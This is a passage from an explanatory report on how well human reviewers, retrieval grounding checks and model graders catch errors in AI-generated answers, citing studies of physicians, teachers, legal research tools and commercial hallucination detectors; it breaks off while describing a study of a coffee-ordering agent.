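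Teachers shown the harsh grade ended up about 1.4 points from the fair grade on average if they thought it came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.3 points, or 22%. For the lenient grade, the supposed source made no statistically significant difference.

The error that remained under the human label matters more for companies than the 22%, which has attracted the most attention. The proposed grade was 3 points off, and teachers who believed a colleague had chosen it left nearly half of that error uncorrected, even with the right answers marked in front of them. Under the AI label, they left somewhat more uncorrected in one of the two cases. Much of the problem may therefore come from reviewing someone else's answer at all, and training employees to distrust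 AI wouldn't solve it.

The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were younger, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The differences between some of these groups could be due to chance, but they suggest that a company's most enthusiastic users of AI may not be its best reviewers. Beck and colleagues similarly found that participants with favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong suggestions, while sceptics were more accurate overall.

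Reviewers may also miss errors because errors are rare. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 4 of 18 drafts were faulty, and the researchers suspected that the physicians' attention had slipped because most drafts were fine. In the support example, only 1 answer in 50 is wrong, so a reviewer may approve dozens in a row without finding an error and conclude that reading quickly does no harm.

Beck and colleagues tested whether early accuracy affects later judgments by making the first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how people judged the next seven. But three correct suggestions may be too few to make reviewers complacent, and no experiment described here followed reviewers through weeks of mostly correct output.

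Fatigue and time pressure probably contribute too. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) notes that vigilance declines with tiredness, interruptions and heavy caseloads. O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing, and would be tempted to skim.

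### Reviewers can also spoil good answers

Some experiments have found automation bias, where people trust AI too much, but in others, professionals made too little use of AI output that was better than their own work.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports a trial at Yale in which more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as revising a financial report. Some worked alone, and others could use one of 13 language models. Experts graded the results on a scale up to 7. On the analytical and writing tasks, people working alone averaged 3.5, and those with a model averaged 4.3.

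Merali also had the models do the same tasks without human help. The weaker models scored about 3.3 to 3.7 and the strongest roughly 5 to 6, but people who used a model submitted work that averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. Merali concludes that participants improved weak drafts and made strong ones worse.

Participants in the trial worked with a chatbot and never received the model's solo answer to edit, so the trial doesn't quite show people making a finished draft worse. They may have given the chatbot only part of the task or used only part of its reply. The grades also measure overall quality, not how many factual errors people removed or introduced, so a person could correct a false figure and still lose marks for a weaker structure.

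Song and colleagues' study comes closer to a direct test because the physicians edited complete drafts. Independent doctors who didn't know which version they were reading rated the unedited drafts slightly higher than the edited notes for completeness (4.34 against 4.23 out of 5) and correctness (4.45 against 4.38). The drafts' advantage was no longer significant when the researchers counted only each evaluator's first rating of a case. The edited notes were more concise. The physicians did remove an invented splint, but their edits did not make the notes more correct on average.

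*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information, although both may be based on the same shadow in the same X-ray. Sánchez describes a trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic cases with access to the language model GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%.

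These results suggest that reviewers are bad at telling when the model is right, not that they always trust it too much. Urging them to be more sceptical would therefore also lead them to reject more correct suggestions, as the sceptics in Beck and colleagues' experiment did, even though they caught more errors. In the support example, if greater scepticism raised a reviewer's recall from 40% to 60%, she would stop 40 more of the day's 200 errors. But if she also spoiled an extra 1% of correct answers, she would spoil 98 more of them.

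### Ways to improve review

One proposal is to highlight doubtful passages for reviewers. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes a test of this by the consulting firm Accenture and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked 140 of the firm's research staff to write two executive summaries with the help of ChatGPT output. One group saw highlighting on correct passages, likely errors and omissions, another saw it only on likely errors and omissions, and a third saw none. Full highlighting improved the detection of errors and omissions but slowed the task. Chakraborty, an Accenture executive, judges that highlighting only errors and omissions struck the best balance, but reports no figures for any of the groups.

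The highlighting came from a hypothetical tool. A real one would have to find the doubtful passages itself, and if reviewers read unmarked text less carefully, they could miss more of the errors it fails to mark. Suppose reviewers normally catch a third of errors, but with highlighting they catch 90% of the marked errors and only 20% of the unmarked ones. A tool that marks 80% of errors would raise the total caught to 76%, but one that marks 10% would lower it to 27%.

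Another proposal is for reviewers to form their own judgment before they see the model's output. This should make the output less likely to sway them. It would also help them catch omissions, because a doctor who has already thought of ketoacidosis will notice that the draft doesn't mention it. Sánchez recommends that clinicians form their own hypotheses first, but presents this as an untested proposal. The physicians in Seoul happened to do something similar when they wrote their own notes an hour earlier, and most of them caught the invented procedure. There was no comparison group that saw the drafts first, so we can't tell how much writing their own notes helped.

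The drawback is that this method takes longer than working without the model. The Seoul physicians took a median of 69.5 seconds to write a note by hand and 32 seconds to edit a draft, and the method requires both. A company could still use it on a small random sample, or on decisions where an error would be very serious. For less important work, a reviewer could, before opening the draft, jot down two or three points that a good answer must contain, though this too is untested.

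Paying reviewers for accuracy has not worked well so far. Beck and colleagues paid participants £1.95 and offered half of them a £0.75 bonus if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference. The bonus was small and most people had little chance of winning it, so a larger bonus or better odds might have worked. Money also can't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the rule the output broke.

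Merali's trial offered a stronger incentive, because any submission graded 5 or higher raised the participant's pay from $15 to $30. People with the best models still averaged about 4.35, although those models' own answers would often have earned the bonus. Every participant was offered the bonus, so the trial doesn't show what effect it had. Neither study paid people for each error they found. Doing so would reward careful reading, but it would also encourage reviewers to report errors that aren't there, unless someone checked their reports.

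None of these experiments varied the number of items per reviewer, so the case for smaller review loads rests mainly on what is known about fatigue. A smaller load is a sensible precaution, but it is clearly not enough, since Biro and colleagues' physicians had only 18 drafts and still missed most of the errors. More time per item may not help much either. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy. When they accounted for attitudes and background, slower participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. Companies can cut the load by sending only doubtful outputs to people, but catching errors then also depends on how well the doubtful outputs are identified.

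A simpler change is to make errors easy to report. Beck and colleagues required some participants to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions, but they also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. The better design therefore depends on which mistake does more harm. A clinic using a tool that drafts replies about medicines, for example, might let staff flag a doubtful reply with one click and leave the rewriting to a colleague.

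Training is popular, but general warnings about model errors seem to do little. Sánchez cites a trial in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy, and notes that efforts to train doctors out of cognitive biases have had inconsistent results. Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the grading experiment, says in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* that "it's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong". The team is developing a course that shows teachers how and when their judgment is likely to fail, but has not yet reported whether it works.

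### From experiments to daily work

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and real reviewers may do better or worse. A doctor at work may know the patient, and she knows that a mistake could hurt someone, but she may also be answering messages at the end of a long day with nobody watching. Study participants often suspect that the researchers are looking for mistakes, which should make them more alert than usual.

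Real clinicians can also ignore the draft, an option the experiments often left out. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. These professionals used only 19.4% of the AI drafts. Fewer faulty drafts will reach patients if staff discard most of them, so the results from Biro and colleagues can't be applied to every draft a hospital's system produces.

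They may still apply to the drafts that staff do use. Clinicians presumably choose drafts that look good, which filters out clumsy drafts more reliably than plausible ones with a hidden error. The logs record only which drafts people used, so they can't show whether the replies were right.

Reviewing drafts may not save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care doctors at a rural health system. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with responses developed with health professionals, and concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the AI's replies than writing their own. In Seoul, by contrast, drafts cut the time per discharge note by more than half. The tasks differ, since a discharge note mostly reorganises information already in the record, while a reply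 to a patient often requires a new medical judgment. When editing is slower than writing, staff who are short of time can abandon the drafts or stop editing them properly.

Reviewers' skill may also change over months of use, which a one-hour experiment can't detect. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance became routine, doctors working without it found such growths in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4%. This was a single before-and-after comparison, so other changes could explain the fall. The AI also marked images rather than writing text. But if people who approve a model's drafts every day lose practice in the same way, a company that measured its reviewers only at launch would overestimate how many errors they catch a year later.

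## What do retrieval and grounding checks catch?

Grounding checks catch many claims that the retrieved documents don't support. In tests of three companies' checks, recall ranged from 35% to 92%, and the two checks with the highest recall wrongly flagged a third or more of the correct answers. Grounding checks can't catch a false claim that a retrieved document supports.

### How retrieval prevents errors

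On its own, a language model answers from what it learned in training. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection*, the documentation for one of these checks, says the training data includes only public data available at the time. If a shop changed its returns policy last week, the training data won't include the change, and the model may describe a typical policy instead.

Retrieval-augmented generation gives the model the company's policy. The company splits its documents into short passages and indexes them for search. When a customer asks about returning shoes, the system finds the passages that best match the question, adds them to the prompt and tells the model to answer from them. The model can then repeat the 30-day limit from the page instead of guessing. If the policy changes, the company edits the page instead of retraining the model.

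Errors remain even with retrieval because the search may return the wrong passages and the model may add details of its own. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) compared three tools on questions about the same set of documents and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 responses: 2 of 15 from Google's NotebookLM, 6 of 15 from ChatGPT and 4 of 10 from Gemini. These samples are too small to rank the tools with much confidence. Faulty responses averaged four errors each for Gemini and three for NotebookLM, so one unsupported claim is a good reason to check the rest of the answer.

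### How a grounding check works

A grounding check tests whether an answer is supported by the evidence the system had, not whether it is true. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) defines the target this way because such a system is meant to answer from its passages. An answer can fail by contradicting the passages or by adding details that they don't contain.

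Many checks first split the answer into separate claims. For each claim, the check finds the most relevant passages and estimates whether the claim must be true if those passages are. *Deepchecks* (2026) describes a commercial testing product that works this way and then combines the results into one score for the answer. The open-source tool RAGAS has a language model judge each claim and, according to *GSAR* (2026), reports the fraction of claims that the passages support. If the score is below the company's threshold, the system can block the answer, send it to a person or ask the model to try again.

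Suppose a customer asks a shoe shop's assistant about a refund, and the answer makes three claims (the scores are invented):

| Claim | Best supporting passage | Score | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You can return unworn shoes within 30 days. | Current returns page | 0.97 | Yes |
| Return postage is free. | Last year's delivery page, still in the index | 0.96 | No, it now costs $6 |
| Your refund will arrive within 24 hours. | None | 0.05 | No, it takes about five days |

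With a threshold of 0.7 for each claim, the check flags only the third claim. If the system deletes that sentence and sends the rest, the customer learns the right deadline but expects free postage. The check worked as designed, because the old page supports the claim about postage.

A single score for the whole answer can lead to a different result. Two of the three claims have support, so the answer scores 0.67. A threshold of 0.7 would block the whole answer, but a threshold of 0.6 would let it through, including the false claim about postage. In an answer with ten claims, one invented claim lowers the score only to 0.9, which passes either threshold. A company that worries about single false claims should therefore check the lowest claim score as well as the overall one.

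Retrieving the new postage page too might not help, because a check that accepts support from any passage would still pass a claim based on the old page. *GSAR* points out that earlier methods give all supported claims equal weight, whatever the kind of evidence. The shop would do better to remove the old page from the index.

### Commercial grounding checks

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a check that treats each sentence of an answer as one claim and requires one or more of the supplied texts to support all of it. A developer can supply up to 200 texts of at most 10,000 characters each. The check returns citations for each supported sentence and an overall score from 0 to 1, which roughly matches the fraction of supported claims. In one of Google's examples, an answer correctly names James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* and then lists Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet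 as its stars. The second sentence gets no citation, even though Winslet was in the film, and the answer scores 0.54. The default threshold for citing a text is 0.6. Google says the check takes less than half a second, fast enough to run on every chatbot reply.

Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's platform for building with language models, gives each answer two scores. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, one measures whether the source supports the answer, and the other measures whether the answer is relevant to the question. If a user asks for the capital of Japan, "The capital of UK is London" is irrelevant even if the source supports it. The developer sets a minimum between 0 and 0.99 for each score and chooses whether the system blocks low-scoring answers or only reports them. The source can have up to 100,000 characters, the question 1,000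 and the answer 5,000.

Bedrock's default version of the check, Classic, is strict. It lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, and AWS doesn't support it for conversations. An assistant that chats and reasons needs the Standard version, for which AWS suggests starting with thresholds of 0.7.

Caylent, a consultancy, used Bedrock's check on a chatbot it built for a legal services firm. *Evaluating Contextual Grounding in Agentic RAG Chatbots with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, by a Caylent engineer, reports that the check worked well on short, isolated questions but often gave well-grounded answers low scores as conversations went on. Caylent switched to a language model with its own scoring instructions and found the results more stable. The article gives no figures. The Standard version may handle these conversations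 better.

Microsoft's check gives a yes-or-no result and works best in English. It has a fast mode for live use and a slower one that explains which parts of the answer lack support. The limit on source length, previously 55,000 characters per request, now depends on the mode. An optional preview feature rewrites unsupported text to match the source.

Automatic correction can introduce an error when the source is out of date. In one of Microsoft's examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%," so the feature changes the answer to 4.5%. If the bank had raised its rate to 5% after July 2024, the correction would have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Microsoft tells developers to keep their sources accurate and up to date.

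Vectara, which sells retrieval systems, trained a separate model to detect hallucinations. Vectara's *Hallucination evaluation* describes the model's score as a probability, so 0.95 means a 95% chance that a summary is consistent with the search results. The company suggests starting with a threshold of 0.5. If the probabilities are accurate, an answer with a score of 0.6 will pass despite a 40% chance of containing an error, so a bank would probably want a higher threshold.

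### Checking answers against formal rules

Amazon also offers automated reasoning checks, which test an answer against a set of rules. The developer uploads a document, such as an employee benefits policy, and the software turns it into formal logic with defined variables. When the assistant answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into the same variables, and the software tests whether the answer is consistent with the rules. For a shoe shop, the variables might include the number of days since purchase and whether the customer has worn the shoes. If the shop's return period is shorter than 40 days, the check could then prove that "you can return them" is wrong for a pair bought 40 days ago. It can also flag an unstated assumption, such as that the shoes are unworn.

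The proof covers only what the policy's variables capture. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who says he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. The check might accept this if the policy has no variable for whether the note is fake. The translation into logic can also go wrong. The check supports only US English and can't start until the answer is complete. It reports problems without blocking anything, so the developer has to decide how to handle them.

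AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Taken literally, this is little guide to how many errors the check catches, because a check that approved every answer would score 100%. AWS also claims that Bedrock's guardrails as a whole filter over 75% of hallucinated responses in retrieval and summarisation. That figure does measure errors caught, but it is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a guardrail could filter every hallucination by blocking every answer. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* claims that its model detects hallucinations better than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but both are now old models.

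### What tests of the checks found

*HalluMix* (Emery, Goitia and colleagues, 2025) tested Microsoft's and Google's checks and an open version of Vectara's model on about 6,500 examples, including summaries, answers to questions and single statements. Half of the examples were not supported by their documents. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Test | Check | Recall | False-alarm rate |
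|---|---|---|---|
| Emery and colleagues | Microsoft | 80% | 22% |
| Emery and colleagues | Vectara, open version | 84% | 33% |
| Emery and colleagues | Google | 92% | 45% |

In the earlier example of a support assistant that gives 10,000 answers a day, 200 of them wrong, Google's check would catch 183 errors at these rates and flag about 4,500 correct answers. Microsoft's would catch 159 errors and flag about 2,200 correct answers. Only about 1 in 25 of the answers flagged by Google's check would be wrong, and about 1 in 15 for Microsoft's, which is too few to justify blocking every flagged answer.

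False alarms may be less common in practice than in these tests. Emery and colleagues added ten irrelevant passages to supported examples but none to unsupported ones, which made the supported examples harder to recognise. They also assumed that human-written summaries were faithful to their documents, although writers sometimes add facts from elsewhere. A developer could reduce false alarms by lowering the threshold for the Google and Vectara scores below the 0.5 they used.

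The recall figures may be too high, because some of the errors were easy to catch. For example, the researchers created unsupported summaries by pairing summaries with unrelated documents. Microsoft's check also returned no result for 304 of the longest examples, which are usually the harder ones. The researchers work for Quotient AI, whose detector came first in the test, with a recall of 93% and a false-alarm rate of about 29%.

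A second test of Microsoft's check had very different results. In *Exposing the Limitations of Azure Groundedness Service in Detecting Hallucinations*, Shelf, a company that sells knowledge-management software, swapped the answers to 250 questions and left another 750 unchanged. The check caught 88 of the swapped answers, a recall of 35%, and wrongly flagged 33 of the others, or 4%. The form of the answers may explain much of the difference. Many answers in Shelf's data are just a name or a date, and a date on its own contains no claim to compare with a passage. Emery and colleagues had expanded one-word answers into full sentences.

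Both tests relied largely on errors that researchers had constructed. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) used errors that models had made on their own. The researchers collected 3,224 answers from three models and had several people label each one. About 35% contained a hallucination. They tested general methods instead of the named products. The best method was a prompt asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to judge each answer. It caught 82% of the faulty answers, and 60% of the answers it flagged were faulty, which implies that it also flagged about 29% of the answers without hallucinations.

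Chen and colleagues found that natural errors were much harder to detect than constructed ones. They trained a detector on labelled examples and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high. The detector scored 0.996 on a benchmark where a model had produced the wrong answers on request, but only 0.663 on natural errors. A company that tests its grounding check only on constructed errors may therefore greatly overestimate how well the check works.

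Long documents made the task harder still. The Claude grader's F1 fell from 0.71 on source texts under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on those over 5,000, and the trained detector's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. Five thousand characters is only two or three pages, and many contracts and insurance policies are far longer. Even after training, a single human annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers combined several judgments.

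Specialised detectors do not seem to be much better than general models at identifying unsupported text. *HalluGuard* (2025) compared several specialised detectors with general models on balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Random guessing would score 50%. The specialised detectors scored about 76% to 77%, and GPT-4o scored 76%.

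*Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG* (Sardana, 2025) is more positive. It reports that some detectors consistently found incorrect answers with high precision and recall in six applications. The study's code comes from Cleanlab, which sells one of the detectors it compares. The results may be sound, but a buyer would want to repeat the test on their own documents. Newer models may also do better than the ones in these tests, most of which date from 2024 or earlier.

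A company can catch more errors by running the same check several times. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested four versions of a check on answers about European heart guidelines. A single run found 36% to 41% of 59 confirmed hallucinations, but three runs together found 71% to 80%. More than half of the errors that the three runs found turned up in only one of them.

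This is roughly what would happen if each run missed errors at random. With a recall of 38%, the chance that at least one of three runs finds an error is 1 − 0.62³, or 76%. But the auditors looked only at questions that some version of the check had flagged. Errors that every run missed are not among the 59, so the true recall is probably lower. Three runs also cost three times as much, and a company that acts on every flag gets the false alarms from all three. When the researchers required at least three of the four versions to agree, recall was 64%, but only about half of the flags were correct.

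### Citations in legal research

In legal research, an answer needs sources that exist, support the point and are still good law. An invented citation is fairly easy to catch because a program can look up the case in a database. A real case that doesn't support the claim will pass this lookup, so a person or a grounding check has to compare the claim with the text of the judgment. Retrieval should make invented cases rarer, since the model can copy citations from real documents, but the model can still misstate what the court held.

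Magesh and colleagues at Stanford University tested leading legal research products in 2024 and found false answers and citations that did not support the answers. The products retrieved real legal documents, which some vendors had advertised as a way to avoid hallucinations.

In July 2025, the testing company Vals AI put 200 questions about US law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and to ChatGPT for its report *VLAIR* (2025). Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing who had produced them. The legal products averaged 80% for accuracy, the same as ChatGPT. Lawyers who answered the same questions without generative AI scored 71%, according to a Business Wire press release about Alexi's results. The legal products beat ChatGPT by 6 points on whether their citations were relevant and valid.

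The evaluators gave each answer up to three points, and an answer that reached the right conclusion with a minor error got two, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that one answer in five was wrong. They lowered the score for sources both for citations that didn't support the answer and for law that had since changed. Vals AI didn't count invented citations separately, so its results can't show whether invented or unsupportive citations are now the bigger problem.

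The comparison also leaves out all the market leaders, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and a vendor with poor results has more reason to do so, so the published scores may be higher than those of the market as a whole. One or more of the participants are also Vals AI customers.

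Finding the right documents was often the hard part. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions that involved the law of more than one jurisdiction. One question asked how many states require hospitals to use a standard application form for financial assistance. The reference answer named Colorado, Maryland and New York, and noted that Colorado had repealed its law effective July 2025. None of the legal products found all three. ChatGPT correctly named two states whose laws were in force, but cited an article instead of the laws.

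ChatGPT also did better than the legal products at citing sources, but only on questions that needed the latest information. It searches the open web by default, while legal products often search only their own databases. A closed database makes the model less likely to rely on an unreliable page but may not contain last week's rule change.

### Errors that a grounding check misses

If an answer to the hospital question lists Maryland and New York, a grounding check can confirm that both states have such a law, but it can't detect that Colorado is missing unless a retrieved document mentions it. A company has to test the search separately. It can collect real questions, have staff mark which page answers each one, and count how often the system retrieves that page.

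Omissions can get through even when the system has the right page. Suppose the shoe shop's page allows returns within 30 days but excludes sale items, and the assistant tells a customer with a sale pair only about the 30 days. The page fully supports that statement. According to AWS, Bedrock treats a whole answer as relevant if any part is, so its relevance score wouldn't reveal the omission either. An automated reasoning check might, if the developer had included sale items in the rules. Some companies use model graders to score completeness, but a grader also needs information about what a complete answer would contain.

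A model can also reason badly from correct text. For example, a customer who bought shoes on 3 March asks on 5 April whether she can still return them. The page allows returns for 30 days, so her deadline was 2 April, but the assistant tells her she is in time. A strict check might flag this reply because the page doesn't state it, but it might also flag the correct reply, that she is too late, for the same reason. A more lenient check has to do the date calculation itself and can make the same mistake as the assistant.

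The model can even apply the wrong body of law. One of Vals AI's questions asked about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised that it was about selling securities, but some of the AI products answered it as a real estate question. An answer that quoted California's real estate law accurately could pass a grounding check and still be useless to the client.

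The published recall figures don't cover errors in the sources. Chen and colleagues say they measure consistency with the retrieved text, not whether that text is true, and Emery and colleagues used labels that also depend only on the documents. If 50 of the support assistant's 200 daily errors came from outdated pages, a check that caught 80% of unsupported answers would stop at most 120 of the other 150, or 60% of the total. To prevent the 50 errors from outdated pages, the company would have to keep its pages current, for example by giving each one an owner and a review date.

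## How reliable are models that grade other models' outputs?

On clear pass-or-fail questions, a good model grader agrees with a person about as often as two people agree with each other. Graders do much worse when their criteria don't cover the kind of error that occurred, or when they don't have access to the evidence. In one deployed ordering system, automated grading caught only 2 of the 9 recurring faults that people found.

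Unlike a grounding check, which only compares an answer with documents, a grader can apply any criterion a team can write down, such as whether an answer is complete or whether an agent should have handed a case to a person.

### Building a grader

A grader is usually an ordinary language model with a carefully written prompt. For the support assistant, the prompt might contain the customer's question, the assistant's answer, the refund policy, and a criterion such as "Fail the answer if it promises a refund or deadline that the policy doesn't contain." The team adds a few examples of answers that should pass or fail and asks for a verdict and a short reason. The reason lets staff check whether the grader failed an answer for the fault they care about.

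A pass-or-fail verdict is easier to check than a mark out of ten, because two people may mean different things by a seven. It also seems to be more stable. When *JudgeSense* (2026) reworded the same grading requests for 25 graders, agreement fell on all four tasks, by 0.181 on the task that used an ordered scale and by at most 0.057 on the others.

Teams can break a broad quality into several pass-or-fail points. *More than a Judge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that grades the reports of freelance software testers. For writing quality, two models from different companies work through a checklist separately, and the system then resolves their disagreements. The paper compares the system's grades with the average ratings of six experts on reports from three projects. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.70 to 0.82 for writing quality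 and 0.89 to 0.97 for coverage of the requirements. Individual experts agreed only moderately with one another, so their average was a steadier target than any one expert's ratings.

EvalGen, a research tool described in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), automates much of the work of creating checks for a model's outputs. It suggests criteria based on the application's prompt, and the user edits them. For each criterion, it writes several candidate checks, as code or as prompts for a grader model. Meanwhile, the user gives sample outputs a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those judgments.

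In a test with 16 labelled outputs per task, EvalGen's checks caught 33% of bad outputs on a medical task, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. On a product-description task, they caught 73%, with a false-alarm rate of 39%. Newer models would probably do better, but a team can't tell how accurate its own grader is until it has compared the grader's judgments with people's.

To calibrate a grader, people label a set of outputs, the grader scores the same outputs, and the team calculates the grader's recall and false-alarm rate. The people should label the outputs before seeing the grader's verdicts. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) displayed the verdict on its labelling form, and acknowledges that this pulls labels towards the verdict. The team should also hold back some labelled outputs when writing the grader's prompt, because a prompt adjusted to fit 50 examples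 will look better on those 50 than on new ones.

Many users of model graders don't calibrate them with experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that 13 of 49 studies validated their grader without any human expert, and another 21 used one to four experts.

A team can run a grader on every output or on a sample. Among the practitioners who tried EvalGen, some wanted to stop bad outputs before users saw them, and one wanted a daily email with results from a sample. Blocking outputs requires a much lower false-alarm rate than reporting on a sample.

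### When people change their standards

Calibration assumes that people know what they want the grader to look for, but they often work this out only as they read outputs. *Who Validates the Validators?* calls this "criteria drift". In its study, nine practitioners used EvalGen, mostly to check a model that extracted well-known names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how many outputs did this, they wanted to pass those that were mostly proper nouns.

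Suppose a manager labels 200 support answers and decides after the first 80 that an answer about returns must link to the returns page. If she had already passed 10 returns answers without the link, a grader that applies the new rule perfectly will appear to raise 10 false alarms. A team that trusts the old labels may then make the grader worse by adjusting it to match them. The manager needs to relabel the first 80.

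Drift does not always improve people's standards. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) asks whether people are refining their standards or just reacting to the outputs in front of them. The two practitioners who relaxed the proper-noun rule may have realised it was too strict, or got used to a model that kept breaking it. If a company lowers its standards to match its assistant, the measured error rate will fall even though the answers are no better.

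Reading some outputs before writing the criteria helps, and one participant thought EvalGen should make everyone look at 20 outputs first. But a new model or prompt can produce new kinds of error and make the criteria drift again. At the university that Szymanski and colleagues observed, experts revised their criteria while looking at a grader's ratings, but couldn't immediately see how each change affected the scores. They made only minor edits.

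### Correcting a measured failure rate

A grader's raw failure count includes false alarms and leaves out the errors it missed. In the earlier example, an automatic check flagged 650 of 10,000 answers, or 6.5%, although only 2% were wrong. A company that knows its grader's recall and false-alarm rate can work backwards to the true rate. The flagged answers consist of the errors that the grader catches and the correct answers that it wrongly flags:

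flagged rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

Rearranging this gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

With 6.5% flagged, a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the true rate is 0.015 / 0.75, or 2%. Epidemiologists have long used this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders and adds a confidence interval, which matters because small mistakes in the inputs can change the answer a great deal:

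| Flagged rate | Recall | False-alarm rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | 80% | 5% | 2.0% |
| 6.5% | 80% | 4% | 3.3% |
| 6.5% | 80% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 6.5% | 60% | 5% | 2.7% |

When errors are rare, most of a grader's flags are false alarms, so its false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers it flags) matters most. To estimate that rate to within one percentage point, a company would need people to label about 1,800 correct answers. If people instead read 1,800 random answers and counted the errors, the company would know the error rate itself to within about 0.6 points. A company that needs only a single estimate of how often a rare error occurs would therefore do better to have people count errors than to use a grader.

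The correction is worthwhile when the company can reuse the calibration, for instance to track the error rate daily for a month. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reuse is possible in principle even when the graded model changes, provided the grader's own error rates stay the same. But a new model may make subtler mistakes, and then the grader's recall will fall. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes a safer arrangement, in which people keep reviewing a planned sample and the grader's scores make the estimate from that sample more precise.

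The formula's result becomes unstable if recall is only slightly higher than the false-alarm rate, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In the study of recommendations, one of the grader's two error rates was estimated from just three labelled items in a set of film data, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. If the grader flags nothing, the formula gives an error rate of zero or less, however many errors there are.

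### How often graders agree with experts

Some of the best results come from software design. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two people independently marked 28 responses against 852 pass-or-fail criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single model grader agreed with a person on 89.9%. A majority vote of nine graders agreed with one of the people on 92.4% and with the other on 89.7%.

Agreement varies more in medicine, where *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found rates from 66% to 96% in 13 studies, with a median of 83%. The standard a grader is compared against can matter as much as the grader. One grader agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time, and a vendor could truthfully report either number.

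The wording of the criterion matters too. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested model graders on replies to users who showed signs of psychosis. Agreement between the graders' majority vote and the clinicians' consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.74 overall but ranged from 0.34 on one criterion to 0.97 on another. An overall figure could therefore hide a criterion on which the grader is unreliable.

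Adding more graders does not reliably fix grading errors. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), GPT-5.5 passed 17 of 50 medical answers that the stricter of two clinicians had failed. Requiring all four graders to approve an answer roughly halved that number, but the best single grader did about as well. The clinicians agreed only moderately with each other (a kappa of 0.47), so it is also unclear which of them the graders should have matched.

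A grader can agree with experts on most answers and still have very low recall. In the support example, 98% of answers are right, so a grader that passed everything would agree with a perfect expert 98% of the time and catch no errors.

### What a deployed grader missed

*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) measured recall on an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. Its grader gave each conversation a pass or fail for understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate automatic gate decided whether the conversation passed overall. The researchers compared the results with a thorough human review.

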